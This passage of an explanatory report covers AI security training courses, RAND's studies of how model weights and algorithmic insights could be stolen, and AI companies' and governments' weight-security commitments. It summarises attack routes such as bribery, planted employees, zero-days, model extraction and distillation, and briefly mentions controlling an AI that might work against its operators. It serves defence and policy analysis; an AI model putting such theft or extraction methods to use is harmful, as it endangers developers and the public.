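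A similar course, AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security*, lasts two to six weeks and requires no security background. Each day covers one weakness and one defence against it. On one day, participants study a 2011 break-in at the security company RSA and then build a system whose credentials work only on approved devices, unlike an ordinary password, which a thief can use from any computer. Another day covers the theft of model weights from a chip's memory while the model is running.

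A few weeks of training cannot turn a beginner into an experienced security engineer, but it may be enough for other jobs. AI Security Forum expects its students to become better at judging proposed security designs and discussing how to protect AI systems. People who write AI policy or assess grants could use those skills without running a company's defences. Open Philanthropy lacked this kind of knowledge when it tried to judge candidates in 2018.

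### Heron and courses for security professionals

The Heron AI Security Initiative works mainly with people who already have security careers. Ezra Hausdorff directs it, and its head of cyber security, Nitzan Shulman, has more than six years' experience in security research. Chaver has recommended Heron's advisers to people who want to work on protecting AI infrastructure. The AI Security Forum lists Hausdorff, Shulman and Chaver among the people at its 2025 meeting in Tel Aviv, along with investors, university researchers and an engineering manager from Meta.

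Heron's four-month fellowship puts experienced security professionals into small research teams with expert advisers. According to the listing *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, applicants need a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography but no experience with AI. The teams aim to produce publishable research, technical reports or working prototypes that anyone can use. Applications for one round closed on 27 December 2025. On the application form, Apart Research's *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, candidates rank three projects.

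The fellowship avoids some of the problems Open Philanthropy had in 2018. Fellows work between 8 and 30 hours a week, mostly from home, and those at the lower end can keep their jobs. They receive $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they complete, which is little compared with a senior security salary but may be enough for a side project. Heron can also see how they work before anybody gives them a permanent job or access to secrets. But eight hours a week for four months is only about 140 hours, and some fellows may return to their old work afterwards.

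AISB also turned to professionals for its second course, which it planned for Singapore from 20 to 26 April 2026. It asked for at least five years of practical security experience, cut the course from four weeks to seven days and planned for 10 to 12 participants. Gade led it with Shulman. Applicants did not need to know anything about AI, because they would learn the basics before they arrived. The organisers chose a week that overlapped with Black Hat Asia, a large security conference, and ended just before another, DEF CON Singapore, so security professionals travelling to those events could add the course to their trip.

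The subjects changed along with the students. The second course began with who might attack an AI system and how, instead of with cryptography and networks. One day covered data centres, including their power supply and physical security, and another dealt partly with how to control an AI that might work against its operators. Participants also studied RAND's report on protecting model weights.

### Evidence for the two approaches

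Chaver thought the field most lacked mid-career security engineers, particularly those who had worked at AI companies, the largest cloud computing firms or national security agencies. That favours courses for professionals, because they can learn the basics of AI risk much faster than a beginner can gain ten years of security experience. Chaver wanted Coefficient Giving to fund such training. This was a personal opinion after what Chaver called a "relatively shallow" investigation, but it fits the complaints 80,000 Hours had heard from employers.

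Motivation is harder to teach. In the discussion of Bloomfield's review, one participant said that many companies and security professionals deliberately do not try to defend against governments, and ignore harm to outsiders. Participants can learn during a week in Singapore why an AI company should think differently, but that may not persuade any of them to leave a better-paid job. AISB gave preference to applicants already interested in the risks of advanced AI or in very capable attackers. That is a sensible way to use ten places, but it means the course cannot show whether the approach would work on security professionals in general.

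Zabel and Muehlhauser expected security jobs in AI safety to appeal more to people who already worry about AI than to other security experts. These people may also accept lower pay and less prestige. But most of them lack security experience, and even after a bootcamp they need an employer who will train them for several years. Large technology companies can provide that training, but a small AI safety charity usually can't.

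The published results do not show which approach works better. The descriptions of Open Philanthropy's three training grants give the purpose of the money, but not how many people finished or what they did next. When AISB advertised its second course, it did not report what the first group went on to do or explain why it had changed its audience. The organisers may have decided that professionals were the better investment, but working with Heron or the chance to recruit around two conferences could also explain the change.

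A useful test would be to count how many participants are working in AI security after a year or two, and compare them with similar applicants who did not get a place. The comparison is needed because people who apply for these courses are already more likely than others to enter the field.

The clearest record of anyone moving into security is a comment under the 2019 post. The commenter wrote that Zabel and Muehlhauser had prompted them to apply to a six-month internal programme at Google, and that they would start as a security engineer the following Tuesday. The commenter was already worried about catastrophic risks and would learn from professionals at a company that could afford to provide the training. Another reader later asked how the move had gone and where the commenter had ended up.

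## RAND's study of how AI model weights could be stolen

In 2018, Open Philanthropy looked for a security expert who could work out which protections would deter which attackers. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that works mostly for governments, later did this for AI model weights. It published an interim report in 2023 and the final version, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in May 2024. AI companies and lawmakers have since taken up the report's five levels of protection.

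### Who wrote the study and who paid for it

Sella Nevo led the study. Four co-authors of the final report also worked at RAND, and the fifth, Dan Lahav, came from the security company Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular. Irregular's own summary of the study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists Lahav as chief executive. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, co-authored the interim report.

RAND said only that "gifts from RAND supporters" had paid for the study. Open Philanthropy was a large donor to RAND at the time. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a $5.5 million gift from April 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. Luke Muehlhauser, who had argued for security careers in 2019, recommended both. Four more gifts followed under Open Philanthropy's AI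 programme.

| Date | Amount | Use | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training programme and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | The training programme and the research fund | Good Ventures |
| 2024, probably July | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
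| August 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |

The July date is an inference from Open Philanthropy's description of its August 2024 gift, where it mentioned earlier support from July. The six gifts total $32 million, and Open Philanthropy had awarded $18.5 million of that before the final report came out.

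Matheny decided how to spend all of these gifts, so the amount that went to the study of weights, if any, is not public. The research fund is the most likely source, because it was meant to produce information for policymakers about emerging technology and security. But the study came from RAND's Meselson Center, which also works on biological threats, and Open Philanthropy gave RAND a separate $14 million for biosecurity, again at Matheny's discretion. RAND also has many other donors. Its *How We're Funded* lists them for the 2025 financial year, when RAND's revenue was $469.7 million, but doesn't match gifts to studies.

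People at RAND and Open Philanthropy had close ties. RAND's president, who controlled the gifts, had helped write the interim report, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, appears in the final report's acknowledgments for help with editing, reviewing or strategy. But Open Philanthropy was backing an institution and a leader it admired, and its descriptions of the gifts don't show that it set out to fund research on the theft of model weights.

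### Thirty-eight ways in

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, or 31 according to the report's conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Another six worked on information security for governments, and six were prominent in the security industry. The rest were specialists in insider threats and independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations. The researchers also searched academic papers, government guidance, company reports and news stories.

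The study used these sources to list 38 attack vectors, or routes towards a model's weights, in nine categories. The list starts with everyday hacking, such as guessing passwords or attacking outdated software, and also covers bribery, tampered equipment from suppliers, wiretaps, armed break-ins and a military takeover of the building.

For each route, the team looked for a case in which attackers had used it. If it found none, it kept the route only if several experts said there had been cases that were still secret, or if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely. The second exception mattered mainly for attacks specific to AI, which had little history.

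Many of the precedents are mundane. The break-in at LastPass, which makes a password manager, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee hadn't updated the software. Attackers also put spyware on the iPhones of staff at the security company Kaspersky. RAND also noted that anyone could buy a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of the device it is plugged into.

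Model weights had already leaked from AI companies. RAND cited press reports of one clear leak of a leading model, which nobody could undo, and a second, more debatable one. The reports were about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Most of the precedents come from other industries, so they show that a method works but not how often anyone will try it on an AI company. They are more useful for convincing security experts that certain tools used by states exist, since even some senior experts had not heard of these tools or had assumed they were impossible.

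### Five classes of attacker

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", or OC. It defined each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation, because the same intelligence agency may spend a week on one target and five years on another. The last column of the table below shows how many routes RAND estimated would give each class a better than 20 percent chance of success.

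| Class | Roughly equal to | Budget | Routes open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | 10 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | 15 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | $1 million | 29 |
| OC4, standard state operations | 100 specialists with state resources, for a year | $10 million | 37 |
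| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | $1 billion | 38 |

The number of open routes rises most steeply from OC2 to OC3, where it almost doubles. OC3 includes insiders, such as an unhappy senior researcher, who may have little money or hacking skill but already have access. RAND put them in the same class as crime syndicates because defending well against either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ.

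A company that is safe from criminals may still be vulnerable to states. The table of scores lists nine attack routes that a state could use but the first three classes of attacker could not. RAND's text gives the number as eight in one place and "about a dozen" in another, which gives some idea of how rough the exercise was.

### One route through the table

One of those nine routes is "candidate placement", which means getting an agent hired by the target company. RAND scored every route for every class from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points.

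| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees ("social engineering") | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a software flaw unknown to its maker (a "zero-day") | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Candidate placement, in which an attacker gets its own recruit hired, scores 1 for attackers up to and including crime syndicates. It scores 3, a chance of 40 to 60 percent, for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. The higher scores for states are plausible because a state can give a recruit a convincing background and wait years for the right vacancy.

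RAND used the scores to put each protection in the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. Protections aimed at planted employees therefore start at level 4, where the company periodically tests the integrity of its staff and runs a more advanced programme against insider threats. A basic insider programme starts at level 3, because crime syndicates already score 4 on bribery.

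These numbers are for an attack on an average technology company with only the most common defences, so they do not apply directly to an AI company that has invested heavily in security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, and a complete theft may need several such steps. For example, a planted employee succeeds by getting a job in the right team, even before copying anything.

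Each score also covers only one attempt by one attacker. A route with a 10 percent chance of working gets a score of 1, but if ten independent attackers each try it once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. RAND's label for a score of 1, "likely infeasible", therefore understates the risk to a company with many attackers.

### From level 3 to level 5

Each of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, should stop the attacker class with the same number. RAND gave each level a "benchmark", a list of the minimum measures a company would probably need to reach it. A company can meet much of SL1 by using modern cloud services with sensible settings. SL2 mostly requires applying the usual security measures without gaps, and it includes keeping weights on servers rather than laptops. It does not cover insiders, though RAND considered them one of the biggest risks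 for a company at that level.

The demands become much heavier from SL3 upwards.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Storage of weights | Central storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | A network with no outside connection, except for copies in commercial use |
| Access to weights | Through software that makes copying difficult | Through specialised hardware | Under supervision, for everyone |
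| Suppliers | As secure as the company itself | Only approved software, with audits of the code in hardware | In-house, or an extremely reliable source |
| Testing | Elite outside team, which also tests insider threats | Repeated attempts to steal the weights | Active search for unknown flaws |

At SL3, the company tries to leave attackers as few openings as possible. A researcher can still work with a model, but only through a program that answers questions and has no command for copying the weights. This defends against dishonest employees and against outsiders who have stolen an employee's password.

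At SL4, a company has to assume that a state may know of flaws in almost any program, so the most important protections have to be in hardware. One example is a physical limit on how much data can leave the system. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the only connection out carries one megabyte per second. Copying them would take about 23 days even if the thief used the whole connection, which gives the company time to notice. The model's answers are text, which takes up far less space, so many users could still get them.

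RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some thought it would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought it would fail and harm legitimate use. They agreed much more about "confidential computing", which protects data while a processor is working on it, so that even someone who controls the machine cannot read it. RAND judged in mid-2024 that this would be a major improvement but was not yet ready for everyday commercial use.

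SL5 changes how a company works. If a critical system fails, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault, even if the repair takes longer. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get personal protection. RAND also wanted the model to take the same time over every answer, since response times can reveal information, as they did with the password-checking machine in Arbital's example.

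In 2024 RAND stated that no company could reach SL5. Its list of recommended measures left out any that would need new scientific research, but several still needed development. One was a specialised device that would hold weights securely and limit how the rest of the system could use them. RAND also expected that companies would need help from national security agencies and that some of the work would take years.

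### Why companies and funders wanted levels

General security frameworks had been moving away from fixed levels. The best-known American framework, from NIST, lets each organisation set its own requirements, which makes sense when the organisation is mainly risking its own money. RAND argued that this approach works less well when a theft could harm the public, because two companies can both report "strong security" and mean different things.

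Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023 that promised stronger protections for more capable models. According to RAND, such policies often named the attackers a model should be safe from but did not yet include concrete plans for stopping them. RAND's benchmarks for each security level gave companies a first draft of those plans, and companies could refer to a level without publishing details that would help a thief.

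The levels made it easier for funders to judge security work, which Open Philanthropy had found difficult. A grantmaker with no technical background can ask which class of attacker a project would stop and which missing measure it would supply. SL5 was particularly convenient for funders because nobody could reach it yet, and RAND had named some of the things that had to be invented or developed first. Philanthropists could pay for those without covering a company's ordinary security costs.

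The numbered security levels also made it easier to argue publicly about AI companies' security. According to an automatic summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on an effective altruism forum, most AI companies were only at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. That claim is easy to understand and repeat, but outsiders can hardly check it because companies keep much of their security secret.

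### Doubts about the levels

None of RAND's five security levels guarantees safety from a determined state. RAND defined SL1 through SL4 by what a system "can likely thwart", but SL5 only as something that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. Some of its experts thought no system could ever seriously hinder such an operation, while others believed SL3 was enough against any attacker. RAND's higher benchmarks are therefore a compromise between people who disagreed about the basic facts.

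If the pessimists are right, a funder might do more good by preparing for what happens after a theft than by working towards SL5. But strong security can still be useful. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers could carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-class ones. To steal from a company at SL4, a state would have to use one of those few, and most states and all criminals would probably fail.

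RAND mostly assumed that the thief was a foreign state acting in secret. It warned that protecting model weights would be much harder for companies in countries whose own intelligence services carry out operations at home.

Another worry is that companies will treat the levels as a test to pass. A level is defined by which attackers it stops, but its benchmark is a list of measures. A company can install everything on the list and still leave its weights easy to steal, for example by forgetting a copy on a badly protected server. Companies may also find a measure such as complete network isolation too disruptive, choose something milder and call it equivalent.

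RAND anticipated some of this, writing that the benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that they should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. That warning has limited effect once other people use the levels in promises and rules. Testing would be better evidence than a checklist, and RAND included mock thefts at SL4. But no company could test for SL5 this way, because it would have to hire 1,000 specialists and give them a budget of $1 billion.

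The estimates behind the levels are also rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore the team's judgment of where opinion centred after several rounds of comments and some workshops, not averages. Opinions varied most about state attackers, who are the reason for having SL4 and SL5.

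RAND thought its scores were more likely to be too low than too high. Officials told the team that the public never hears of the vast majority of advanced state attacks. States also reuse their tools, so one more operation costs them far less than building everything from scratch. These are good reasons, but the scores could still be too high. People who defend against spies for a living may overestimate them, and readers can't check the secret cases they mention.

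The scores are probably out of date too. RAND measured attackers by their people, time and money, and warned that new tools could make existing attacks easier. AI agents can now do part of a skilled hacker's work. A small group may therefore be able to run an operation that would have needed a much larger group in 2024, and a company that has not changed its defences may now be one security level lower.

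### The sequel on algorithmic insights

RAND's first study did not cover the techniques used to make AI models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied these "algorithmic insights" in a second RAND report, published on 20 July 2026. Twenty experts contributed to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten by completing worksheets. The team also interviewed eight experts individually. Philanthropic gifts and grants again paid for part of the work, along with RAND's own income.

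The sequel uses the same five attacker classes and lists 44 attack vectors. Of these, 38 are listed as inherited from the first study, but the two lists do not match exactly. The new one includes seduction, for example, and no longer has a separate entry for password guessing. The six new vectors include watching a researcher's screen, learning things from former employees, and "elicitation", or drawing information out of someone in an apparently innocent conversation.

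These methods would be nearly useless for stealing terabytes of weights, but they could work for stealing a good idea, which may fit into a few sentences. The small size of ideas also helps weak attackers. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

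Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, to add to the original levels. The new levels rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with code names and lists of authorised people. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and staff face strict rules on foreign travel and must report certain relationships. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, remote work on the protected ideas is banned, and the company may need living quarters on site.

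Rules that compartmentalize information could damage the research they are meant to protect. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and the strictest compartments prevent this. Experts disagreed about whether the benefits would justify the harm to research. They also disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms. Some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential for defending against states.

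The sequel does not recommend that companies guard every insight, and it takes no position on which ones to share. It points out that a technique for better medical reasoning and one that makes weapons easier to build have very different effects when they spread. A company may also spend heavily on protecting an idea that a competitor discovers independently a few weeks later.

### Whether weights are the right thing to guard

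Someone can also copy much of what a model does without stealing its file or learning its maker's methods. In "model extraction", an attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers to reconstruct its weights. In "distillation", the attacker trains a new model to imitate the answers. Both are hard for a security team to prevent, because a company that sells access to a model has to give its customers answers.

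RAND's first study included extraction and distillation but did not consider either easy. It scored extraction 1 for all attackers below the level of a state, 2 for a standard state operation and 3 for a top-priority one. Distillation scored the same, except that crime syndicates got a 2. RAND marked these scores as likely to change quickly, and most of its experts agreed that nobody knew much about attacks specific to AI. To make copying harder, its benchmarks include limiting how many questions one account can ask and looking for suspicious patterns, though an attacker can respond by opening more accounts.

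In the sequel, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had rivalled leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. They credited this partly to new methods, including distillation from models trained to reason step by step.

The DeepSeek example is weaker than it first appears, because the $5.6 million the company reported spending covered only the final training run and none of its earlier research. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also did not claim that DeepSeek had distilled another developer's model. The case shows that a developer can get close to the leaders without stealing their weights if it has skilled researchers and a lot of its own hardware.

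The value of guarding weights therefore depends on who might steal them. A criminal group that could never train a leading model can run a stolen one, and would find a clever training method or a million recorded answers much less useful. Weight security is most useful for keeping models from such groups, which were one of the two main worries behind the 2019 argument for security careers.

Securing model weights does less to address the other worry, that theft would intensify a race between AI developers. A government or company with its own chips and researchers can still build on stolen methods, or narrow the gap by training a model to imitate a rival's answers. Even perfect security for weights would therefore protect only part of a leading developer's advantage.

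Weights are still a reasonable place to start. They can reveal some of the methods behind them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weight security as a necessary part of protecting insights. Weights are also the one asset that a company can lock away without controlling where its researchers travel and whom they talk to. As an example of a reasonable compromise, the sequel describes a company that secures its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it expects thieves to target the weights.

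## The security promises of AI companies

AI companies began promising in writing to protect model weights in July 2023, ten months before RAND published its full report. The first promise was brief and general, but within two years some companies had specified which attackers they meant to stop and which model capabilities would require that protection. They also kept the right to revise these promises, and Anthropic has revised its own.

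### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. One was to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". According to JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, each company would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and limit access to people whose jobs required it. Each would also set up a programme to detect insider threats, in line with the protections for its most valuable trade secrets.

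Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, had already warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, according to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The government had also briefed the main AI companies on cybersecurity. Eight more companies made the same promise on 12 September, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which calls weights "the most essential part of an AI system".

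The promise on weights had little force because nobody outside the companies would check it, and a company could "invest" very little and still keep it. The text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* also limits the promise to "models in scope", meaning models more powerful than any already released.

The companies promised to protect their model weights to the same standard as their own trade secrets. A company that guarded its trade secrets badly could therefore keep its promise while guarding its weights just as badly. Even a careful company might consider only its own losses from a theft.

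### Promises tied to a model's abilities

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a major AI company. The policy grouped protections into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs). For models that could greatly increase the risk of a catastrophe, Anthropic promised ASL-3 security, which meant that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. The company also promised to pause training if it couldn't meet the standard in time.

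The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also applied to models the company had not released, which can still be stolen. Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model only if the model was far enough below the danger thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place.

A company's security staff normally have to compete for money and engineers with teams that bring in revenue. A rule that the company cannot release its next model without certain security controls can help them, because it makes those controls part of the product schedule and gives executives a reason to pay for them.

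OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, promised to strengthen security before any model reached "high" risk, so that nobody could bypass its safeguards by stealing the model. The April 2025 revision listed the kinds of controls that a model with "High" capability would need, including layered defences, restricted access and independent audits. OpenAI did not assign a RAND level to each capability, so an outsider cannot tell from the framework which class of attacker the controls are meant to stop.

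Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It recommended security in line with level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers. But the company said it was adopting the principles behind RAND's levels and not the benchmarks, which list the measures needed to reach each level. It also warned that it might not follow the recommendations if other developers did nothing similar.

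Chaver has described RAND's report as a voluntary industry standard that appears in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But a company that adopts RAND's security levels without the benchmarks has committed to a goal while remaining free to choose how to reach it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that competition for recruits helps such practices spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalled asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. After a few had done so, he wrote, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and pressure from governments could also explain why several companies published frameworks within a year of each other.

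### Who ASL-3 was meant to stop

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to its model Claude Opus 4. The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests. Anthropic therefore applied the protections as a precaution and kept the option of removing them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

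The security standard aims to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. It specifies who counts as most attackers.

| Attacker | Within the standard in May 2025? |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State-backed programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| State-backed programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic | No |
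| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No |
| Employees who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No |

Anthropic left the strongest outside attackers out of its ASL-3 security promise because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. A government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that can help a beginner. That reasoning is sound for weapons, but it does not address the other worry from 2019, that a rival might use stolen weights to catch up in a race to build more powerful AI, and ASL-3 did not promise to stop a state that wanted the model for that purpose.

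ASL-3 is also easy to confuse with RAND's level 3. RAND's level is meant to stop insiders who have access to the weights, whereas ASL-3 does not cover them. Conversely, ASL-3 covers state-backed attacks, but only those aimed at many targets at once.

### The controls in practice

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3 and described a few of them publicly. Those few are easiest to understand in the order a thief would encounter them.

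Anthropic's computers run only approved programs, which should block less sophisticated spyware if a criminal tricks an employee into opening an infected file. A stolen password alone doesn't give the criminal access to the model weights. Anyone who needs that access must use a physical security key, explain why they need it, and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. Anthropic had discussed this two-person rule publicly in July 2023, nearly two years earlier.

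A thief might also try to change the company's software so that it sends out the weights. For its most sensitive code, Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes and a digital signature on every change. Claude helps review routine changes. This saves time, but it means the company relies partly on Claude to protect the systems that hold its models.

The last obstacle to stealing model weights is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that store them. RAND placed this measure at its level 4. In May 2025, Anthropic's limits were still "preliminary", and the company expected to lower them over time until stealing weights unnoticed became very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into much of its network. The work had an immediate benefit, because engineers had to find out which data were leaving the company's systems and why before they could set the limits.

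Anthropic had expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees for security. In May 2025 the figure was 5.2 percent, including people in "security-adjacent roles". This is one of the few public figures on how many people an AI company assigns to security, but without a definition of "security-adjacent", outsiders cannot compare it with the figure at a bank or a cloud provider.

Outside auditors had examined the initial design of the controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also hires people to attack its systems and holds several standard security certifications. These show that a company follows recognised procedures, but they do not test whether a determined thief could steal a particular file. Anthropic acknowledged that its first attempt at ASL-3 would "almost certainly not be perfect".

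### A change to a footnote

Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the new protections. Its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes the change as "a minor revision" to a footnote. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider working for a state.

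The footnote classed any insider as "sophisticated" if they had continuing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, even if they had no special skill or foreign backing. These insiders could steal the weights most easily.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered its requirements at the last minute so it could meet them. He welcomed the new protections but thought safety policies should not work this way. In the amended footnote, Anthropic said it was committed to improving its defences against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels.

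The change was arguably minor. The two-person rule makes theft harder for a dishonest employee even if the standard doesn't mention such employees. Anthropic had also published a non-binding plan in October 2024 that included a structured insider threat programme, simulated insider attacks and fake model weights as bait for intruders. Several of the plan's measures appear in the 2025 report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic removed any protections when it changed the footnote.

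Greenblatt's objection is still strong because the timing affects the value of the whole policy. A company ties security to a model's abilities so that it has to meet the standard even when doing so is expensive or delays a product. If executives can change the standard a week before the deadline, the security team has less power to insist on it. Outsiders also learn less from an announcement that the company has met its own standard.

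### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but the more demanding security measures are mostly recommendations for the industry.

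In two of those recommendations, Anthropic says that developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level meant to stop standard state operations. One covers AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The other covers AI that could replace all of a company's researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic adds that even insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, should not be able to use the models to cause a catastrophe. This standard is much stricter than the footnote of May 2025, but Anthropic has not committed to meeting it alone.

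Its explanation is that one careful company cannot make the industry safe. If it stopped to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose influence and the ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument is weaker for weight security than for most other precautions, because protecting one company's model leaves one fewer for thieves to take, even if they may then rob another company. The argument still applies to the burden of level 4 security, which could slow a company down while its rivals save the money and time.

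Anthropic now publishes some of its security plans in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". It promises to report openly on whether it meets them. One goal was to start "moonshot" research projects on unconventional ways to keep out the world's best-resourced attackers, and Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had done so. Another is to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. The company hopes that public goals will push employees to do work they might otherwise neglect, as it believes its earlier commitments did.

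One part of the policy is still conditional on a model's abilities. Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It may rarely know enough about its competitors to be sure that the condition applies.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the rewrite a mixed review. It welcomes the roadmap and regular risk reports that Anthropic now publishes, though both depend largely on the company's account of itself. It also considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. Its main concern is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

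### California and the European Union

Some governments have turned parts of these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies its main requirements to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it uses cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

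SB 53 covers insiders but sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer can comply by carrying out a modest plan. The main change from the White House commitments is that a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. That is a small sum for the largest AI companies, although a public lawsuit might hurt them more by damaging their reputation.

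The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The theft of model weights counts as unauthorised access under this rule only if it leads to death or injury. Developers would probably not have to report a spy who copied a model and kept quiet about it under that category.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. They must also choose measures that meet the goal, such as encrypting stored weights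 and restricting who can access them.

The code does not require a particular RAND security level, but like RAND's work it begins with which attackers a company should be able to stop. Regulators can ask a company why its measures would stop the attackers it has named, which they could not usefully ask about a promise to "invest in cybersecurity". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

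### How secure the companies are

No public measurement shows which of RAND's levels any company has reached. The most specific outside estimate comes from a May 2025 conference talk by Lisa Thiergart, who had left her post at MIRI to help lead a group working towards level 5. She guessed that most leading companies were finishing level 2 or moving firmly into level 3, that a few of the most advanced might be starting on level 4, and that some were much lower (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*).

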